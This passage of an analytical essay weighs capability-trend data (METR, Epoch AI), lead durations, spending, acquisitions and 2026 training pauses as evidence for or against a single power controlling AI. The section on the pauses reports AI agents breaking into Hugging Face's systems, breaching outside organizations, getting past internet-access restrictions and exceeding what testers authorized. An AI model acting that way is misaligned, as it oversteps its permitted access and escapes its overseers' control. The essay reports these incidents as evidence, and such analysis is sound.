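METR, another research organization, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length was three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected the model it uses to estimate these lengths, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

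Experts have tended to expect less progress than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Tetlock similarly found in 2005 that simple extrapolation beat expert judgment. Someone who used Popper's argument in 2023 to dismiss every forecast of AI capability would have done worse than someone who extended the existing trend.

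Extending the past trend in a straight line would also have produced errors. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Someone who started from GPT-4's score and assumed the old rate would have expected about 154 by September 2026, which is 13 points too low, or nearly a year's progress at the current rate. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The trend depended on its conditions, as Popper said trends do, and new methods seem to have made it steeper.

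METR's figures leave even more room for disagreement. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later readings by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. Over one year, these rates would multiply the horizon by 3.6, 17 and 8 respectively. Three forecasters who each used one of these rates would all be right that AI will improve, but their predictions of how much would differ by a factor of up to nearly five.

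### What a capability trend leaves out

As with Moore's law, a forecaster in early 2024 could have predicted higher scores without knowing that reasoning models would produce them.

A trend in the best score also doesn't show who will hold it. The first five reasoning models on Epoch AI's list of record-holders are OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. The line would fit these scores equally well whether one company had made all five models or five companies had made one each. The trend therefore supports forecasts of the best AI's abilities, but not a forecast that one agent will control it.

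It has not produced agreement about the long run either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists debate threats to humanity with "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, has suggested that such differences are a matter of mood. Fisher and Severini report that he attributed his own concern to being "mildly depressed". If the disagreement is about what people and governments will do with AI's capabilities, more data about those capabilities would not change anyone's mind.

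### How long anyone stays ahead

The argument from a decisive lead depends on somebody getting far ahead and staying there. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the next longest lead, o1's, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

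These figures count models, and a company's new model often takes the lead from its own earlier one. Among the five reasoning models above, the lead changed four times but passed to a different company only twice. The same pattern appeared in September 2026. On 7 September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on a rival index by Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led alone, with another Anthropic model second. The count of 17 is good evidence that no model stays ahead for long, but weaker evidence that no developer does.

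In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong goes further, reasoning that if the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. But percentages mean little on an index whose zero point Epoch AI chose for convenience, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The length of the lag is easier to interpret.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points, which would take about seven months to cover at the usual rate of progress, so the gap in months depends on how it is measured. Either figure supports the multipolar side, because it means a developer's advantage over the general public lasts well under a year, provided the public has enough computers to run the models.

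The possible singleton could also be a state. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If the American government took control of the companies that build these frontier models, the seventeen changes of lead among their models would not keep power divided. A seven-month lead may still be too short to be decisive, and China would have time to react.

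These figures mostly describe models that outsiders can test, so they understate a developer's lead if it keeps its best model to itself. If developers withhold more releases for safety, the public indices will become a less reliable guide to who is ahead.

### Spending and acquisitions

Capital spending is better evidence for consolidation. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the year before, much of it on AI data centres. Rosa Luxemburg thought a rising minimum cost of doing business would be a sign that large firms were winning. These totals don't measure that minimum, but they suggest that few newcomers could afford to compete at the frontier.

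Spending is divided among four large companies and is still far from concentrated in one. Amazon later raised its planned spending to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, but that is less than a third of the four companies' combined total. The companies with the most computers also don't always have the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both led the capability tables, and neither is among the four. However, they depend on larger companies for much of their computing power, which makes them less independent than one might assume from their rankings.

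The supply of chips is more concentrated than that of models or data centres. Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion*. A supplier that nearly every developer needs could in principle decide who gets to compete. But it would not be a singleton unless it could defy the governments that regulate its exports.

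Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face* (2026) says Nvidia has promised to leave the site open. If Nvidia broke that promise, independent developers would find it harder to share their work, and open models could fall further behind.

In another deal, SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, bought the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI responded in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intends to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date. The purchase therefore also distanced OpenAI further from both companies. Neither purchase merged two leading developers of AI models, which is the kind of merger that a forecast of a single developer requires.

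### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own models breached outside organizations. In September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what testers authorized it to do.

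These pauses are the kind of reaction Jedlička thinks AI scenarios leave out. They show that developers under heavy competitive pressure can stop, at least briefly, and they count against any claim that people's decisions make no difference. They also began with accidents whose timing nobody had predicted.

It is too early to say whether these barriers changed much. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause delays about half a point of progress on Epoch AI's index. That is smaller than the margin of error on a single model, since Epoch AI's range for o1 is 140.9 to 143.7. Someone who thinks, like Barnett and colleagues, that barriers only delay technology can fairly say that these barriers were small and caused only a small delay.

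A longer pause would be a better test. If several leading developers stopped for a year and the best score stayed flat, that would show that the trend depends on their choices. If the score kept rising because others took over the work, that would support technological inevitability, but a singleton would also be less likely in the short run because the leaders would have lost their lead. A developer that paused alone would also lose ground, so a company racing for control would be reluctant to pause.

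Developers could also turn pauses into a lasting agreement. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press noted that the companies would be policing themselves, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. An enforceable version might become a plural settlement or even a singleton, depending on how much it covered and whether signatories could leave.

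### Readings that would count for or against an endpoint

People who forecast how the AI race will end can make the data more useful by saying in advance what would change their minds. The table suggests some possible results that could. The thresholds are judgment calls, and no single result would be enough by itself.

| Measure | Reading by October 2026 | Would favour consolidation | Would count against it |
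|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the top of Epoch AI's index | About seven weeks per model | One developer leads for several years by a growing margin | The lead keeps passing between developers even after AI does most AI research |
| Lag of open models | About four months | It grows to several years | It stays at a few months and many groups can afford to run the models |
| Lag of Chinese models | About seven months | It passes fourteen months and keeps growing | It disappears, or China sometimes leads |
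| Capital spending | Four companies plan about $725 billion | One company accounts for more than half | New companies take a growing share |
| Acquisitions | Purchases of a sharing site and a coding tool | Leading developers buy one another | Regulators block such mergers or break up the results |
| Pauses | Weeks long and voluntary | One authority can stop everyone else and continue itself | Several independent powers enforce limits on each other |

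Even if the figure in the second row doesn't change, a short lag is weaker evidence against a decisive lead if AI improves so quickly that four months are enough to disable a rival. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can detect a sudden acceleration, such as the one some people expect when AI automates AI research. If one developer suddenly accelerated while the others continued at the old rate, that would be the strongest warning in these data that a decisive lead was forming.

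The readings so far count against the view that a single developer is already extending its lead over the rest, and slightly support the view that a small group of companies in one country is doing so. They can't refute the claim that AI will end in a singleton at some unspecified time. If the lead keeps changing hands, a supporter can say the decisive breakthrough has not come yet, and if open models catch up, that they will fall behind later.

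Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance that a singleton will ever form. One thinks that if it does, it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, and the other allows 10,000 years. If ten years pass without a singleton, the first person should lower the estimate to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43%.

The second person should still say almost exactly 60%, because ten quiet years are likely under either outcome. Someone who names no period never has to change the estimate because of quiet years, since a longer period would always fit.

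Evidence can still weaken the reasons for a claim that gives no date. If decades of data show that leads in AI are short, Bostrom's argument from a decisive lead will look weaker, and anyone who relied on it should become less confident. But his supporters could still cite his other reasons, such as a growing desire for a world government, which these data don't measure.

Forecasts with dates are riskier to make because they can clearly fail, as Henry Adams's forecast for 2025 has. A forecaster today could give odds that by the end of 2040 one agency will be able to stop every other government and company from training an advanced AI model. Someone who said 80% would get a Brier score of 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. One score would prove very little, but a few hundred scored forecasts about leads, mergers and treaties before 2040 would show whose odds deserved attention.
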